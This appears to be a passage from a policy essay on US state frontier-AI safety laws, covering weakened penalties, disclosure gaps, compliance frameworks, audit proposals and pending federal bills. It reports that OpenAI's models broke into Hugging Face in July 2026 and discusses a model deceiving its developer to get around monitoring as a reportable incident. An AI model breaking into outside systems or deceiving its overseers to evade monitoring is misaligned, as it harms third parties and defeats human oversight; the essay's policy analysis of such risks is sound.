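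Both earlier state laws were weakened before they reached their present form. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. New York lowered its penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Transformer reports that compulsory audits had already been dropped from the New York bill because of industry opposition.

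The narrower reporting rules mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger any of California's disclosure rules and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce it. The Illinois definition probably would not have covered it either, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

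In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### Modest promises and ambitious ones

California's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose one company promises five safety tests and runs all five, while another promises 20 and runs 18. The second company has done more than three times as much testing, but only it has broken its framework and could be penalized under the clause. In Illinois, the first company's auditor would have no missing tests to report.

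The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment it had promised. The same release would not have drawn that accusation if OpenAI had never promised the safeguards.

The advantage of promising little is limited. A framework has to address every subject on the state's list, so a company can't leave out cybersecurity because it is hard. Fines depend on how serious the violation is, so the two missing tests might bring a small fine or none. Companies can also still be held liable under ordinary law, and American courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care rather than proof of it. If the modest company's model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could ask why the company ran only five tests when a competitor ran 18.

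SB 3444 would have removed much of that last protection. The company that promised little would have kept its shield, while the one that promised more could have lost its shield over a missing test unrelated to the disaster, because the bill required no connection between the two. The EU Code makes it harder for a company to promise little. Signatories must define the risk they will accept, justify that choice and judge each model against it, though they still choose much of the standard themselves.

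### Separate documents for the law

Companies have also limited what the law can enforce by keeping their legal compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary safety policies. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of its view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar role alongside its Preparedness Framework.

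Keeping the two documents separate lets Anthropic set itself a difficult goal in the voluntary policy without risking a fine if it fails. But a promise that appears only in that policy may have no legal force, except that the company must not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI may find it harder to keep the two documents separate, since it calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

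Moving a commitment into the compliance document can strengthen it, because breaking it may now bring a fine of up to $1 million, though Zhu counted such moves among the weakenings.

An outsider would have to compare the two documents line by line after each revision to see which promises the law protects. A company could make this much easier by marking every commitment in its voluntary policy as enforceable or not.

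### Floors, ceilings and quiet retreats

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it thought the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that a developer must review its framework every year and must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. This makes it riskier to drop a commitment silently, but a company can still drop one openly. Even if the law had required its framework, Anthropic could have removed its promise to pause as long as it published the new text and a justification. It is also unclear whether one general explanation would be enough for a revision with dozens of changes.

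The laws probably have the most effect on companies that were doing the least about safety. A large developer that had never published a framework now needs one, and the attorney general can act if the developer doesn't follow it. Anthropic described SB 53 as formalizing "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The law therefore requires little of the leading companies beyond what they were already doing.

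The worry is that the leading companies will then do no more than the laws require. A company that has paid lawyers to produce a compliant framework may find it hard to justify the cost of further promises, especially if they could lead to fines. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the three states have effectively created a national standard, so companies that want to do only the minimum now have a single, well-known target.

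Legislators tried to present the laws as minimum requirements. SB 315 encourages, but does not require, companies to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a statement that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". These statements carry no penalty of their own, though a court might consider them.

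So far, companies have not obviously settled at the legal minimum. OpenAI widened its monitoring and Anthropic delayed training, but both did so after the summer's break-ins, so their actions are weak evidence of what developers will do when the public is paying less attention. A better test would compare safety spending before and after 2026 at companies that had already exceeded the minimum, adjusting for how much more capable their models had become.

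### Audits that are harder to pass by ticking boxes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January before Illinois passed its law, proposed a more demanding kind of audit. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and evaluate its practices against outside standards. They would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and would examine security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions. The paper also warned against "abstraction errors", in which people treat an assessment of one component as enough to judge the whole organization. This is close to what earlier sections called reification.

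Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much an audit can establish. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4. Publishing an audit's level would make it harder to pass off a light review as a thorough one, although people could still repeat "Level 2" as a label without reading the report.

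Several of their proposals address weaknesses found in payment-card and pollution audits:

- An audit's conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, and a new model or a serious incident would trigger another review.
- Standard terms would keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry.
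- An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.
- Researchers would look urgently for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Illinois's SB 315 gives auditors access to confidential material and bans fees that depend on the result. But it requires audits only once a year and creates no body to re-check the auditors' work. The first audits are not due until 2028, so the state has time to add such a body.

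Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbors, but for people who study or audit AI systems in good faith. The protection would depend on following good practice and should avoid "a liability gap". It would protect researchers who look for risks and report dangerous flaws, unlike SB 3444, which would have protected developers even if they had stopped looking for risks.

### Federal bills in December 2026

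Congress has not passed a comparable law. The newsletter Transformer praised a June federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan but doubted it would succeed (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*). As of December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to its *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

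The proposals differ in how much they would leave to the companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act does not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so following their own frameworks would no longer be enough. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability provision is close to the opposite of SB 3444, since a developer could publish a framework, follow it fully and still be liable.
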